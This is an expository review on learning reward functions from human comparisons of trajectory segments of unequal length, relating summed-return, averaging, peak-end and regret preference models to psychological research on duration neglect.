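# Duration neglect and human comparisons of trajectory segments of unequal length

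## Segments, summed rewards and the neglect of duration

Reward learning from human comparisons trains a machine to do a task for which nobody can write down a good score. A person watches two clips of the machine's behaviour and picks the better one. After many such choices, a program fits a numerical score, the reward, that accounts for them. Suppose a robot carries a full cup steadily for 10 seconds in one clip and just as steadily for 20 seconds in the other. Which clip is better depends on the job. If the robot is crossing a room to serve a guest, 20 seconds may be slow. If its job is to keep the cup level for as long as it can, the longer clip shows more success. Someone told only to judge how well the robot carries the cup might see no difference. But the usual mathematical model of the person's choice adds up the reward over each clip. If a second of steady carrying has a positive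 reward, the 20-second clip has twice the total, and the person should tend to pick it. Psychologists have often found that length affects people's judgments of extended episodes much less than this model implies.

### From comparisons to a reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent is in some state (the position of the arm and the cup, for example), takes an action, and ordinarily receives a number called the step reward. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from the start of an episode to its end. A trajectory segment is a stretch of that sequence, and its length is its number of steps. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its step rewards, and the partial return of a segment is the sum of the step rewards within that segment. The agent's policy gives each action a probability in each state, and training searches for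 a policy with a high expected return.

A reinforcement learning system can learn its reward from human comparisons instead of receiving it from the environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled this idea up to deep neural networks, on Atari games and simulated robots. Its system runs three processes side by side. In the first, the policy acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward that the current reward model predicts. In the second, the program picks pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories and shows them to a person as clips of 1 to 2 seconds. The person marks one as better, calls the two equally good, or declines to compare them, in which case the program drops the pair. The third adjusts the reward model to fit the labels collected so far. With about 900 comparisons,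 given in under an hour, a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which the researchers had no reward function.

The person judges whole clips, while the policy needs a reward for each step. A formula has to connect the two, and Christiano and colleagues used this one:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

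Here $\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2$ means that the person prefers the first segment, and $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$ is the fitted reward for the state and action at step $t$. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two sums, the right-hand side simplifies to $1/(1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)})$, the logistic function of their difference.

That formula makes two assumptions. The first is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a choice probability through the logistic function. Chess ratings use the same idea to predict who will win. The model does not specify where the scores come from. The second assumption is that a segment's score is the sum of its step rewards. This is the summed-return model, which many papers call the partial return model. A person could follow the Bradley-Terry rule perfectly and still score segments in some other way, for instance by their average quality.

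In the cup example, suppose each step lasts one second and each second of steady carrying has a reward of 0.1. The 10-second clip then sums to 1 and the 20-second clip to 2, so the predicted chance that the person picks the longer clip is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, about 73%. If the longer clip lasts 40 seconds instead, the difference grows to 3 and the chance rises to about 95%, although the robot carries the cup no better than before. If the reward is −0.1 per second, as it might be for a robot that should hurry, the predicted chance of picking the 20-second clip over the 10-second one is only about 27%. The direction of the prediction therefore depends on the sign of the step reward, so adding a constant to every step reward can change predictions when the clips differ in length.

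In practice, Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula slightly by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make some mistakes however large the gap in summed reward is. This caps the predicted probability at 95%, but below the cap a longer stretch of good behaviour still counts for more.

Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, pointed out that summing rewards assumes a human judge assesses each state and action independently and then performs an "accurate unweighted sum" over the whole trajectory. They used the sum themselves, but acknowledged that its appeal lies in simplicity and mathematical convenience rather than in psychological evidence. It is convenient because reinforcement learning algorithms already maximise a sum of step rewards, so any of them can use a reward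 fitted under this assumption directly.

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) observed that nearly all recent work on learning rewards from pairs of segments relied on this assumption, and argued that it was flawed for reasons that go beyond length. The assumption remains in use in *PrefMoE*, where Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a reward model with several specialised components to cope with raters who disagree. The components produce step rewards in a more elaborate way, but the model still sums them over the segment and puts the total into the same Bradley-Terry formula.

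### Films and snapshots

Psychologists considered a version of the same sum before reward-learning researchers did. In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) asked how people judge an extended experience overall, such as a film clip or a medical procedure, and compared two possible rules.

Temporal integration evaluates an experience by adding up the feeling of each moment, which gives the area under a curve of the feeling's intensity over time. One argument that this is reasonable uses a series of painful daily injections. If the difference in suffering between nine injections and seven is the pain of the eighth and ninth, then total suffering is additive. The summed-return model scores a segment in the same way, with step rewards in place of momentary feelings.

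Weighted averaging gives each moment a weight, and the weights add up to one however long the episode lasts. An extra moment therefore takes weight away from the others. Side by side, with $r_t$ for the quality of moment $t$:

$$V_{\text{sum}} = \sum_t r_t \qquad\qquad V_{\text{avg}} = \sum_t w_t\, r_t, \quad \sum_t w_t = 1$$

Fredrickson and Kahneman favoured a special case of averaging in which a few moments get all the weight. They tied this to a contrast between remembering an episode as a film and remembering it as a handful of snapshots. Someone who replays an episode as a film can weight each incident by how long it lasted, whereas snapshots preserve what certain moments were like but not how far apart they were. For the snapshot view, they quoted Milan Kundera's novel *Immortality*: "memory does not make films, it makes photographs."

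The two rules part company over a principle that Fredrickson and Kahneman call temporal monotonicity: adding bad moments should make an episode worse, and adding good moments should make it better. Temporal integration always obeys it. Averaging can break it, as a small example of theirs shows. Someone reports discomfort every five minutes on a scale from 0 to 10. One episode runs 2, 5, 8. Another runs 2, 5, 8, 4, so it contains the whole of the first episode and five more unpleasant minutes. The sum rises from 15 to 19, and by that rule the longer episode is worse. The mean falls from 5 to 4.75, and by that rule it is slightly better. (People who read such reports did rate the longer series as the less unpleasant one.)

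The peak-end rule produces a stronger reversal. Under this rule, the most intense moment and the last one together predict the overall evaluation well. In its simplest form, the rule averages those two moments and ignores everything else. The average is 8 for the first series and 6 for the second, because the second has the same peak but a milder ending.

Duration neglect is a broader claim than the peak-end rule. Fredrickson and Kahneman define it as "little or no independent effect of duration on retrospective evaluations of affective episodes". The word "independent" is needed because duration can also affect evaluations by changing how people feel during the episode. A disgusting film may become harder to bear as it goes on, and viewers may rate the long version as worse than the short one because the later moments felt worse, even if they give no weight to its length. The test is therefore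 whether duration still predicts the evaluation after controlling for how people felt from moment to moment. A person can show duration neglect while knowing very well that one episode lasted longer, if they give that fact little weight.

The cup clips are a clean case because the quality never changes. The mean, the peak and the last moment are the same in both clips, so every averaging rule gives them equal scores and predicts an even split, whichever moments it weights. If the robot wobbled badly in the final second, the scores would depend on the averaging rule. The wobble would dominate a peak-end judgement but be diluted in a plain mean, more so in the longer clip.

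Comparing robot clips differs from the task Fredrickson and Kahneman studied, in which people evaluated what they themselves had felt after an episode was over. Someone who compares clips is judging the robot's conduct, may feel very little about it, and may be able to watch the clips again. Bewley and Lecue still expected that raters might favour the later and more intense parts of a moving clip, so they showed the two clips side by side, looped them endlessly and set no time limit, hoping to weaken the peak-end effect. This precaution is not evidence of how much length mattered to their raters.

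### Where unequal lengths come from

If both segments have the same number of steps, the sum is the mean multiplied by a constant, so ranking by sum and ranking by mean always give the same result. Researchers usually work with segments of equal length. Knox and colleagues assume equal lengths when they set up the learning problem. Yuan and colleagues used 200-step segments in one of the baselines they trained. *PAWS* (2026), a method that trains policies directly on segments, also cuts them to a fixed length, on the grounds that reliable preferences over long trajectories are hard to get from people. But experimenters impose these equal lengths, and behaviour naturally varies in duration.

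Some episodes end early, as when a walking robot falls over or a game is lost. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings from their tasks because an episode that stops when the robot falls gives the agent information about the task that no person has provided. This reason had little to do with human judgment. In the robot tasks, they replaced the ending with a penalty and let the episode continue. Episodes can also end in success. Knox and colleagues call a task variable-horizon if trajectories of different lengths are possible from the same state, and they note that tasks that stop when the agent reaches a goal are typically of this kind. An example is a task in which a robot carries a cup to a table.

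The length of a segment can also depend on how its steps are counted. In the delivery game that Knox and colleagues gave their raters, a van drives across a grid until it reaches its destination or hits a sheep. The segments were three steps long, but some finished after a single step. Such a segment can be counted as one step, or as three steps of which the last two take place in a final state where nothing happens and the reward is zero. The sum is the same either way, but the mean changes because the sum is divided by one in the first case and by three in the second. Anyone testing whether raters average rewards therefore has to specify which steps the average includes.

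Human demonstrations can also introduce differences in length. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* used only the agent's own behaviour, but according to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), later work by Ibarz and colleagues added human demonstrations to the comparisons and assumed that the human trajectory is always better. A person showing how to carry a cup may take more or less time than the robot that tries to copy them, so unless someone trims the recordings, the two trajectories can differ in both skill and length.

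Language model answers have no natural length, and people routinely compare a one-sentence answer with one that fills a page. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known systems of this kind treat the whole answer as a segment of length one, a single action with a single reward. Under that treatment there are no rewards to sum, and the number of words can affect the score only through what the reward model has learned about long and short texts. Agent runs, in which a language model works through a task by calling tools and reading the results, do have multiple steps. One run may finish after five calls and another after two hundred, and a person who has to choose between them faces the same problem as with the cup clips, but with far more to watch and much less chance of keeping it all in mind.

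For the cup, the summed-return model with a reward of 0.1 per second predicts that about 73% of people pick the longer clip, while a rule that ignores duration predicts 50%. Which prediction better matches how people compare segments of unequal length? And what reward does a program learn if it assumes that people sum rewards over each segment when the people labeling its data do not?

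## How summed return and rival rules treat length

Whether the summed-return model favours the longer or the shorter cup clip depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Most comparison data contain no information about that, because they pair clips of equal length, and adding a constant to every step's reward then changes both sums by the same amount.

### The constant that equal lengths hide

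Take a fitted reward function and add the same constant $c$ to every step reward. A segment of $n_1$ steps that used to sum to $R_1$ now sums to $R_1 + c\,n_1$, and a segment of $n_2$ steps now sums to $R_2 + c\,n_2$. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the two:

$$(R_1 + c\,n_1) - (R_2 + c\,n_2) = (R_1 - R_2) + c\,(n_1 - n_2)$$

If the segments have the same length, the last term is zero for every value of $c$. Suppose a second of steady carrying has a reward of 0.1 and a second of wobbling has a reward of −0.3. Ten steady seconds sum to 1, and ten seconds that include two of wobbling sum to 0.2, so the gap is 0.8 and the model predicts a 69% chance that the steady clip is preferred. Subtracting 0.2 from each second's reward changes the sums to −1 and −1.8, but the gap and the prediction stay the same. However, steady carrying now has a reward of −0.1 per second, so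 a robot that maximises the sum would do best to end the episode at once.

A program can therefore learn from equal-length comparisons how much better one kind of step is than another, but it cannot learn the reward zero, the step reward at which one more step is worth neither seeking nor avoiding. The same is true of a dataset with many different lengths if the two clips in each pair are always equally long, because a constant added to every step's reward cancels whether both clips have 3 steps or 200.

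When two clips differ in length, $c$ remains in the formula. If both have the same uniform quality $r$, the modeled log-odds of choosing the first are $r(n_1 - n_2)$. Under the model, a rater who picks the 20-second clip over the 10-second one 73% of the time has rated steady carrying 0.1 above zero, and a rater who splits evenly has rated it at exactly zero.

Knox and colleagues prove that the summed-return preference model is not identifiable in variable-horizon tasks. They call a preference model identifiable if unlimited data from a rater who follows it would be enough to recover a reward function with the same optimal policies as the rater's own, where an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return from every state. The model fails because of the hidden constant in the reward at each step. This constant adds the same amount to every return when all trajectories from a state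 have the same length, which leaves their ranking unchanged, but it can reverse the ranking when lengths differ.

One illustration is a grid in which the agent receives −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every step reward turns −1 into +1. A four-step route to the goal then scores 4 instead of −4, and a hundred-step route scores 100 instead of −100, so the optimal policy becomes to avoid the goal forever. Equal-length comparisons, however many are collected, cannot distinguish the two reward functions.

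Knox and colleagues write that adding a constant to every step's reward will not change the preference probability for any two segments. This result depends on their definition of identifiability, which assumes that both segments in every pair have the same number of steps. Without that assumption, adding a constant could change the probability. For a two-step and a four-step clip on the grid, the summed-return model gives the two-step clip an 88% chance of being preferred when each step is worth −1, and a 12% chance when each step is worth +1.

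Comparing only clips of the same length can also hide a trade-off that the agent needs to get right. In a counterexample from the same paper, with simple numbers put in, an agent can leave a room through a door in one step with a penalty of 10, or take a longer route of two steps with equal penalties. A rater who never errs and sees only one-step clips will always prefer a step of the longer route, whether its penalty is 4 or 6. But the longer route is better than the door only in the first case, where its total penalty is 8 rather than 12. Someone has to compare one step with two to tell which route is better. A rater who sometimes errs would reveal how far apart the two kinds of step are, because errors are rarer when the gap is large, but one-step comparisons still wouldn't determine the constant added to every step's reward.

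Developers have to choose where zero falls on the reward scale. Knox and colleagues report that earlier systems set it by normalising the rewards, squashing them through a bounded function, or penalising large weights in the reward model, and that the papers did not discuss what these choices imply about the task. For instance, centring the rewards on zero gives the average step in the data a reward of zero, so ending an episode becomes attractive when it spares the agent a below-average stretch. The other common practice is to force every episode to the same length. Knox and colleagues suspect that developers do this partly because the learned reward has no fixed zero point, although they found nobody who had justified it that way.

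### What the missing steps are worth

A 10-step clip lacks ten steps that a 20-step clip has. Any rule that compares the two has to give those steps some value, even if nobody writes it down. Call the value $z$ per step and pad both clips to a common length $N$. The difference between the padded sums is

$$\big[R_1 + (N-n_1)z\big] - \big[R_2 + (N-n_2)z\big] = (R_1 - R_2) - z\,(n_1 - n_2)$$

This is the earlier formula with $c = -z$, so choosing the value of a missing step is equivalent to choosing the zero point of the reward.

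The summed-return model sets $z$ to zero, so a clip neither gains nor loses after it stops. An averaging rater instead fills the missing steps at the clip's own mean quality. If a clip with mean quality $\bar r$ is extended this way to $N$ steps, its padded sum is $N\bar r$, and ranking clips by $N\bar r$ is the same as ranking them by $\bar r$. This filler varies with the clip's quality, so a poor short clip gets poor filler.

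Knox and colleagues used $z = 0$ as a partial remedy for the missing constant. They fixed the reward at zero after an episode ends and added segments in which the episode ends before the segment's last step. This helps determine the constant because the data now include comparisons between acting and having finished. In simulations on 100 randomly generated grid tasks, the summed-return model did worse without these early-ending segments.

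They acknowledged that the designer is adding knowledge about the task that the comparisons do not contain, and that people may not value the time after the end at zero. If finishing frees the agent for other useful work, the missing steps have a positive value. Suppose a robot that delivers a cup in 10 seconds can start on the next cup straight away, and a rater values that time at 0.2 per second. Carrying the first cup for ten more seconds, at 0.1 per second, is then a loss, even though carrying has a positive reward.

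Often the episode has not ended at all, and a program has simply cut the recording. What follows the clip is then whatever the rater believes would follow. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, built a model of choice around this point. Their score for a clip is the bootstrapped return, the summed reward plus an estimate $V$ of the reward still to come from the state in which the clip stops:

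$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

They define it for clips of different lengths, and their opening example uses such a pair. A person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly, so each step carries a small penalty. The penalties total 1 for clip A and 2 for clip B, so the summed-return model favours A. But two people who share this goal and can both count the steps may choose differently if they disagree about what happens after the clips end. Someone who thinks A leads into a dead end will sensibly choose B, while someone who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will choose A.

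The reward zero also depends on what the rater believes about the future. Marklund and Van Roy assume that the rater imagines each clip continuing for ever, and that the clip affects this imagined future only temporarily. They show that such choices fit a bootstrapped return that counts each step's relative reward, which is its reward minus the long-run average reward of the imagined future. In the padding formula, $z$ becomes that average. A longer clip replaces some imagined future steps, so its extra steps help only if they are better than what the rater expected.

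If the rater expects the robot to keep carrying the cup steadily after either clip, the expected average is 0.1 per second. Each second of steady carrying then has a relative reward of zero, so the 10-second and 20-second clips tie. This rater adds up every step but makes the same choice here as a rater who averages. Their choices differ when the clips are bad. Between 10 seconds of wobbling and 20 seconds of equally bad wobbling, the averaging rater is again indifferent, but the rater who expects steady carrying afterwards strongly prefers the shorter clip because the robot gets back to steady carrying sooner.

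How far real raters look ahead is uncertain. Marklund and Van Roy point out that the reward functions learned by Christiano and colleagues seemed to reflect anticipated rewards, which suggests that people were judging more than the clip itself. Marklund and Van Roy's experiments were simulations in which every trajectory had three steps, so they provide evidence about false beliefs but not about length. They found that learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state, because the two estimates of the future then cancel. Matching the end states would also help in a study of length, but it would not recover an absolute zero, because the relative reward still includes the average the rater expects. This does no harm in an endless task, where a constant affects every future alike, but in a task that can end early, it matters a great deal whether the designer has measured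 the value of stopping on the same scale.

### Averages, bonuses and fading weights

If a rater scores each clip by a weighted average of its step rewards, with weights that add up to one, then adding $c$ to every step reward adds exactly $c$ to every clip's score, whatever its length. The constant therefore cancels when two clips are compared, even if their lengths differ. Pairs of unequal length can reveal the reward zero only if the rater's judgment responds to length, so no amount of data from a pure averaging rater would reveal it. Fitting the summed-return model to those data would still produce a zero, but it would have no basis in what the rater values.

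The peak-end rule behaves the same way as long as the shift does not change which moment counts as the most intense. Length can still matter indirectly, because a longer clip gives extreme moments more chances to occur. If the robot has a 2% chance of a bad wobble in any second, about 18% of 10-second clips and 33% of 20-second clips will contain at least one. A peak-end rater would then rate longer clips lower on average while giving length itself no weight.

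An additive duration effect gives length a weight that does not depend on intensity. Ariely and Loewenstein (2000), in *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?*, contrast it with the discounted utility model, the standard account in economics, which values a sequence of outcomes at the sum of its discounted parts. Leaving discounting aside, that model makes the value of a constant pleasure or pain proportional to how long it lasts. Extra time therefore matters more at higher intensity, and people should care much more about how long a 110-volt shock lasts than about how long a 10-volt shock lasts. Under an additive effect, they would be equally averse to prolonging either shock, which Ariely and Loewenstein note could lead to extremely poor decisions.

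Schreiber and Kahneman coined the term for their findings on unpleasant sounds, where a longer sound is worse. Clips of an agent can show good or bad behaviour, and a fixed bonus per step would raise a clip's score as much for ten extra seconds of spilling as for ten extra seconds of flawless carrying. Anyone who applies the additive rule to trajectory segments therefore has to decide whether the bonus becomes a penalty when the behaviour is poor and, if so, at what level of quality. This again raises the question of where to set zero reward.

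Another possibility is that raters do add, but earlier steps fade. In a recency-weighted sum, the last step has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on. With a decay factor $\delta$ per step, $n$ equally good steps of reward $r$ are worth

$$r\,(1 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots + \delta^{n-1}) = r\,\frac{1-\delta^n}{1-\delta}$$

At $\delta = 0.9$, ten good steps count as about 6.5 undiminished ones and twenty as about 8.8, so doubling the length multiplies the score by 1.35 instead of 2. No clip of uniform quality can be worth more than ten undiminished steps, however long it is. For the cup clips with a reward of 0.1 per second, discounting lowers the predicted chance of choosing 20 seconds over 10 from 73% to 56%, and of choosing 40 seconds over 10 from 95% to 58%. A researcher who compared only two such durations could easily mistake such a rater for one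 who ignores length.

Reinforcement learning has its own form of unequal weighting, called discounting, which gives the first step full weight and later steps less. Knox and colleagues give a discounted form of the summed-return model. For a clip of uniform quality, the total is the same as with recency weights at the same rate, but the two methods differ when a step is added at the end. Under discounting, the earlier steps keep their weights, so an extra bad moment always lowers the total. Under recency weighting, the earlier steps lose weight as they move further into the past, so a mild ending can improve the score of a bad episode. Knox and colleagues are sceptical of assuming that raters discount exponentially, since research in psychology and economics has firmly established that people do not typically discount that way. A popular alternative is hyperbolic discounting, in which the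 weights fall quickly at first and then more slowly. With weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, ten good steps are worth 2.93 and twenty are worth 3.60, only 23% more, although the total has no upper limit as steps are added.

### Mistakes add up, good steps do not

All the rules so far score a step by how good or bad it is. The regret model of Knox and colleagues scores it by how far it falls short of the best available choice. For each state $s$, let $V^*(s)$ be the expected return from that state if the agent acts optimally from then on. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return if it first takes action $a$ and acts optimally afterwards. The regret of a segment is the sum of the shortfalls:

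$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

The Bradley-Terry rule then applies to the difference in regret, and the person tends to prefer the segment with less regret. An optimal action has no shortfall, so a segment of only optimal actions has zero regret regardless of its length.

Knox and colleagues introduce the idea with two clips from the grid where each step has a reward of −1. The agent takes two steps in each clip, so both sums are −2 and the summed-return model predicts an even split. In one clip the agent heads for the goal and has zero regret. In the other, both steps are mistakes. Each mistake wastes one step and adds another to make up for it later, so the total regret is 4. Most people would presumably prefer the first clip.

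Suppose the goal is six steps away, and one clip shows the first two steps of the direct route while the other shows the first four. The sums are −2 and −4, so the summed-return model gives the shorter clip an 88% chance of being preferred. The regret model scores both clips zero and predicts 50%. The bootstrapped return also predicts a tie if the rater knows the grid, because the steps taken and the steps remaining total six for both clips. A rater who sees no difference between these clips has not forgotten how long they lasted, but was judging only the agent's mistakes, and the agent made none in either clip.

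Indifference to length in trajectory comparisons is therefore weak evidence of duration neglect. The rater could instead be averaging, expecting more of the same to follow, or looking only for mistakes. The cup clips are ambiguous in the same way. If steady carrying is the best the robot can do, the regret model predicts an even split between the 10-second and 20-second clips, even when both loop side by side and raters don't have to remember either one.

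Under the regret rule, length matters once the behaviour is flawed. If a robot loses 0.1 per second by dawdling, its regret is 1 after 10 seconds and 2 after 20, and the predicted chance of choosing the longer clip is 27%. Regret can't fall below zero, so extra steps can hurt a clip but never help it. To distinguish regret from averaging, researchers could show raters pairs of clips of unequal length, some with flawless behaviour and others with behaviour that is equally flawed throughout. A rater who averages should be indifferent in both cases, while a rater who judges by regret should be indifferent only when the behaviour is flawless.

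The prediction also depends on where the segments end. If two segments start in the same state, both run to the end of the episode, and outcomes are deterministic, the regret model reduces to the summed-return model. On the grid, a direct route of six steps has a sum of −6 and a regret of zero, and a detour of ten steps has a sum of −10 and a regret of 4. The difference is 4 under both models, so both give the direct route a 98% chance of being preferred. A rater who looks indifferent to length when segments stop midway can therefore look fully sensitive to it when they run to the end.

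Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable even when both segments in every pair have the same length, so it also avoids the problem of the missing constant. Zero is the lowest possible regret, so the optimal segments are exactly those that no other segment beats. Comparing every pair therefore identifies all the optimal segments, which together show which actions are optimal in every state. If adding a constant to the reward changes which actions are optimal, it also changes the rater's choices. For example, when each step on the grid has a reward of −1, moving towards the goal is optimal, but if adding 2 raises that reward to +1, the rater would prefer segments that avoid the goal.

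A later paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), expresses both models as a sum of some function $g$ over the steps. For the summed-return model, $g$ is the step reward. For the regret model, it is the optimal advantage, $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is the shortfall with its sign reversed. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero by definition, so the regret model in effect sums scores measured against the best the agent could do in each state. If a program assumes that a rater compares summed returns when the rater actually compares regret, it will learn these advantages instead of the rewards. The formula allows the two segments to differ in length, although the paper still assumes that they do not.

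The regret model requires the rater to recognise good behaviour, which is plausible for a delivery van on a small grid but less so for an expert task. It also assumes that people prefer a sound decision with a bad result to a poor decision with a lucky one. Marklund and Van Roy object that the model ties what a person wants to what they believe. If the rater wrongly thinks that the treasure grid wraps around, a program that treats their judgments of mistakes as correct will infer that they value going left.

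Raters may not follow a single rule. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports attempts to steer people towards either summed reward or regret. Their choices came close to the intended rule when they were shown each segment's value under that rule, and also when they were trained in it. Changing only the wording of the question had a weaker effect, which was significant for some rules in some settings. In a follow-up, people had to apply the trained rule to a new task, and for one of the rules their choices did not conform to it, possibly because the exercise was too tiring. These experiments used pairs of equal length with a shared starting state, so they did not test whether instructions can also change how much weight people give to length. But if wording can move people between summed reward and regret, a finding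 about length obtained with one question may not hold for another.

### The rules on one pair of episodes

Summing and averaging rank the discomfort reports 2-5-8 and 2-5-8-4 differently. Fredrickson and Kahneman took these reports, in which higher scores mean more discomfort, from earlier work by Varey and Kahneman. The accompanying description said that recovery was immediate once the episode ended, so readers knew that the shorter episode's missing fourth moment was free of discomfort. The full comparison is therefore between 2-5-8-0 and 2-5-8-4. Padding with zero is correct in this case, and the sum correctly ranks the longer episode as worse. Averaging is equivalent to filling the missing moment with the shorter episode's mean of 5, so the longer episode, which has a 4 there, ranks as better.

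| Rule | 20 good steps against 10 equally good ones | 2-5-8 | 2-5-8-4 | Worse episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Worth twice as much | 15 | 19 | Longer |
| Mean | Equal | 5 | 4.75 | Shorter |
| Peak-end average | Equal | 8 | 6 | Shorter |
| Mean plus $d$ per step | Ahead by $10d$ | $5 + 3d$ | $4.75 + 4d$ | Longer if $d$ is above 0.25 |
| Recency-weighted sum, decay 0.9 | Worth 1.35 times as much | 14.12 | 16.71 | Longer |
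| Sum plus final slope | Worth twice as much | 18 | 15 | Shorter |
| Bootstrapped return | Depends on what the rater expects next | 15 | 19 | Longer |
| Regret | Equal if every step is optimal | 0 to 15 | 0 to 19 | Depends on what was avoidable |

The bootstrapped return matches the sum because the description rules out any discomfort after the end. Regret can only be calculated for a decision, and the reports don't contain one. It would equal the sum if the person could have avoided all the discomfort, and would be zero for both episodes if they could have avoided none of it.

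Ariely and Loewenstein devised the sum-plus-final-slope rule, which adds the last change in the series to the total discomfort, as a warning. The shorter episode ends with a rise of 3 and scores 18, while the longer one ends with a drop of 4 and scores 15. Someone who used this rule would judge the longer episode to be milder, violating temporal monotonicity, even though the rule counts every extra minute in full. A preference for the longer episode therefore shows that people are not simply adding up discomfort, but not that they neglect duration.

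The readers who judged 2-5-8-4 the milder episode could have used the mean, the peak-end rule or the sum plus slope. They could also have used an additive duration effect with a small enough $d$, or a recency-weighted sum with a faster decay, since the order flips once $\delta$ drops below about 0.67. Clips of constant quality, like the steady cup clips, separate these rules much better, because doubling the length doubles the sum plus slope but leaves the mean and the peak-end average unchanged.

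### One family of scores

Several of these rules fit into a single formula with two adjustable numbers. For a clip of $n$ steps with mean quality $\bar r$, let the score be

$$S = n^{a}\,\bar r + d\,n$$

When $d = 0$, the score is $n$ times the mean, which is the sum, if $a = 1$, and the mean if $a = 0$. When $a = 0$ and $d \neq 0$, duration has an additive effect, so each step changes the score by the same amount whatever the quality.

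When $a$ is between 0 and 1, length raises the weight of a clip, but each added step counts less than the one before. Doubling the length of a good clip multiplies the first term by $2^a$, which is 1.41 for $a = 0.5$. Fredrickson and Kahneman allowed for this when they noted that the total weight in a summing rule could be a subadditive function of duration, meaning that two stretches together weigh less than the sum of their separate weights. The recency-weighted sum is close to these rules but has no fixed exponent. At a decay of 0.9, going from 10 to 20 steps corresponds to an exponent of about 0.43, and going from 20 to 40 corresponds to about 0.17. An exponent estimated on short clips may therefore overstate how much length counts for long ones.

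Estimating $a$ and $d$ separately requires pairs that vary in quality as well as length. Extending a clip from 10 steps to 20 changes its score by $(20^a - 10^a)\,\bar r + 10d$. If better clips benefit more from the extra length, $a$ is above zero. If the benefit is the same for all clips, $a$ is zero and any effect of length comes from $d$.

The hidden constant appears again at $a = 1$, where the score is $n(\bar r + d)$, the sum of the step rewards after adding $d$ to each. For a rater who adds, liking length for its own sake is equivalent to a higher reward for every step, so no choice data can separate the two. For a rater who averages, a constant added to the step rewards drops out of the comparison and only $d$ remains. Between these cases, the constant and $d$ affect the score differently as clips get longer, so data with enough different lengths could in principle tell them apart.

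The exponent also depends on which moments go into the quality term. If the discomfort reports are scored as $n^a$ times their mean, with $d = 0$, the longer episode comes out milder only when $a$ is below about 0.18, which gives length almost no weight. If the peak-end average replaces the mean, the longer episode comes out milder for every exponent below 1, so the same judgment is compatible with giving length much more weight. Similarly, on flawless clips, a rater who judges by regret seems to have an exponent of zero if the experimenter scores quality by step reward, but has an exponent of 1 if the experimenter scores it by shortfall from the best action.

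## Experiments in which duration hardly counted

Varey and Kahneman (1992) used written discomfort reports such as 2-5-8 to vary an episode's length while keeping the quality of its moments fixed, which an experimenter has to do to find out how much length counts. Of the early experiments, theirs is the closest to rating an agent's trajectory, because the readers judged someone else's experience and had the whole episode in front of them.

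### Judging another person's discomfort

The reports supposedly came from students paid to sit in a vibrating room, stand in an awkward position or listen to drilling. Readers rated each whole episode from 0 (not bad at all) to 100 (extremely bad). The main set of 24 series covered four ranges of discomfort, such as 2 to 6 or 4 to 8, with each range appearing as a rise and as a fall over 15, 25 or 35 minutes. The rise from 2 to 6, for example, was 2-4-6 over 15 minutes and 2-3-4-5-6 over 25. The mean, peak and final discomfort ratings of each rise or fall were therefore the same at all three lengths.

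When Fredrickson and Kahneman reanalysed the published data, an equally weighted combination of the peak and final ratings accounted for 94% of the variance in the evaluations. Duration had a statistically significant effect but added only 3%. Such percentages depend on how widely the experiment's designer varied each factor, so the 3% is hard to interpret without a comparison. If readers had simply added up the ratings, the totals for the 24 series would have averaged 15, 25 and 35 points at the three lengths, and duration would have accounted for about 83% of the variance.

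These figures describe evaluations averaged over many readers, and an average can hide how each reader judged. Liersch and McKenzie (2009), in *Duration neglect by numbers*, repeated the task with the original instructions and 113 students. One group saw the original kind of number list, and their average evaluations correlated .89 with those from 1992. When Liersch and McKenzie tested the rules on each reader in this group separately, the plain mean fitted 59% of readers best, the peak-end average 19% and the sum 5%. The plain mean and the peak-end average had fitted the group averages almost equally well. Peak-end judgment was therefore less common than one would infer from the 94%, but the finding of duration neglect still holds, because neither of the two leading rules depends on length.

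Duration counted for more when readers saw bar charts instead of lists of numbers. Another group saw each series as a bar chart with room for 50 minutes, so a short episode left much of the chart empty. The sum was the best-fitting rule for 37% of these readers, more than any other rule, and evaluations differed significantly between all three lengths. The published averages imply that the average evaluation rose by roughly 12 points with the charts, from about 42 to 54. With number lists, including a version that showed the empty slots, it rose only from 45 at 15 minutes to 48 at 35 minutes.

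Liersch and McKenzie describe this as eliminating duration neglect, but the chart readers were still far from adding up the discomfort. The summed discomfort more than doubles between 15 and 35 minutes, while their evaluations rose by less than a third. If we take the ratings at face value, the exponent $a$ in the score $n^a\,\bar r$ is about 0.08 for the lists and around 0.3 for the charts, whereas it would be 1 for a reader who adds.

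A second experiment, with 120 students, tested why the charts had this effect. When each chart ended where its episode ended, the effect of duration shrank again, even when longer episodes had visibly wider charts. Readers were apparently judging what share of the chart was filled, which depends on the sum when the chart's width is fixed and on the mean when the chart is trimmed. People who compare agent clips see neither lists nor charts, but the weight they give to length may also depend on seemingly minor details of the display.

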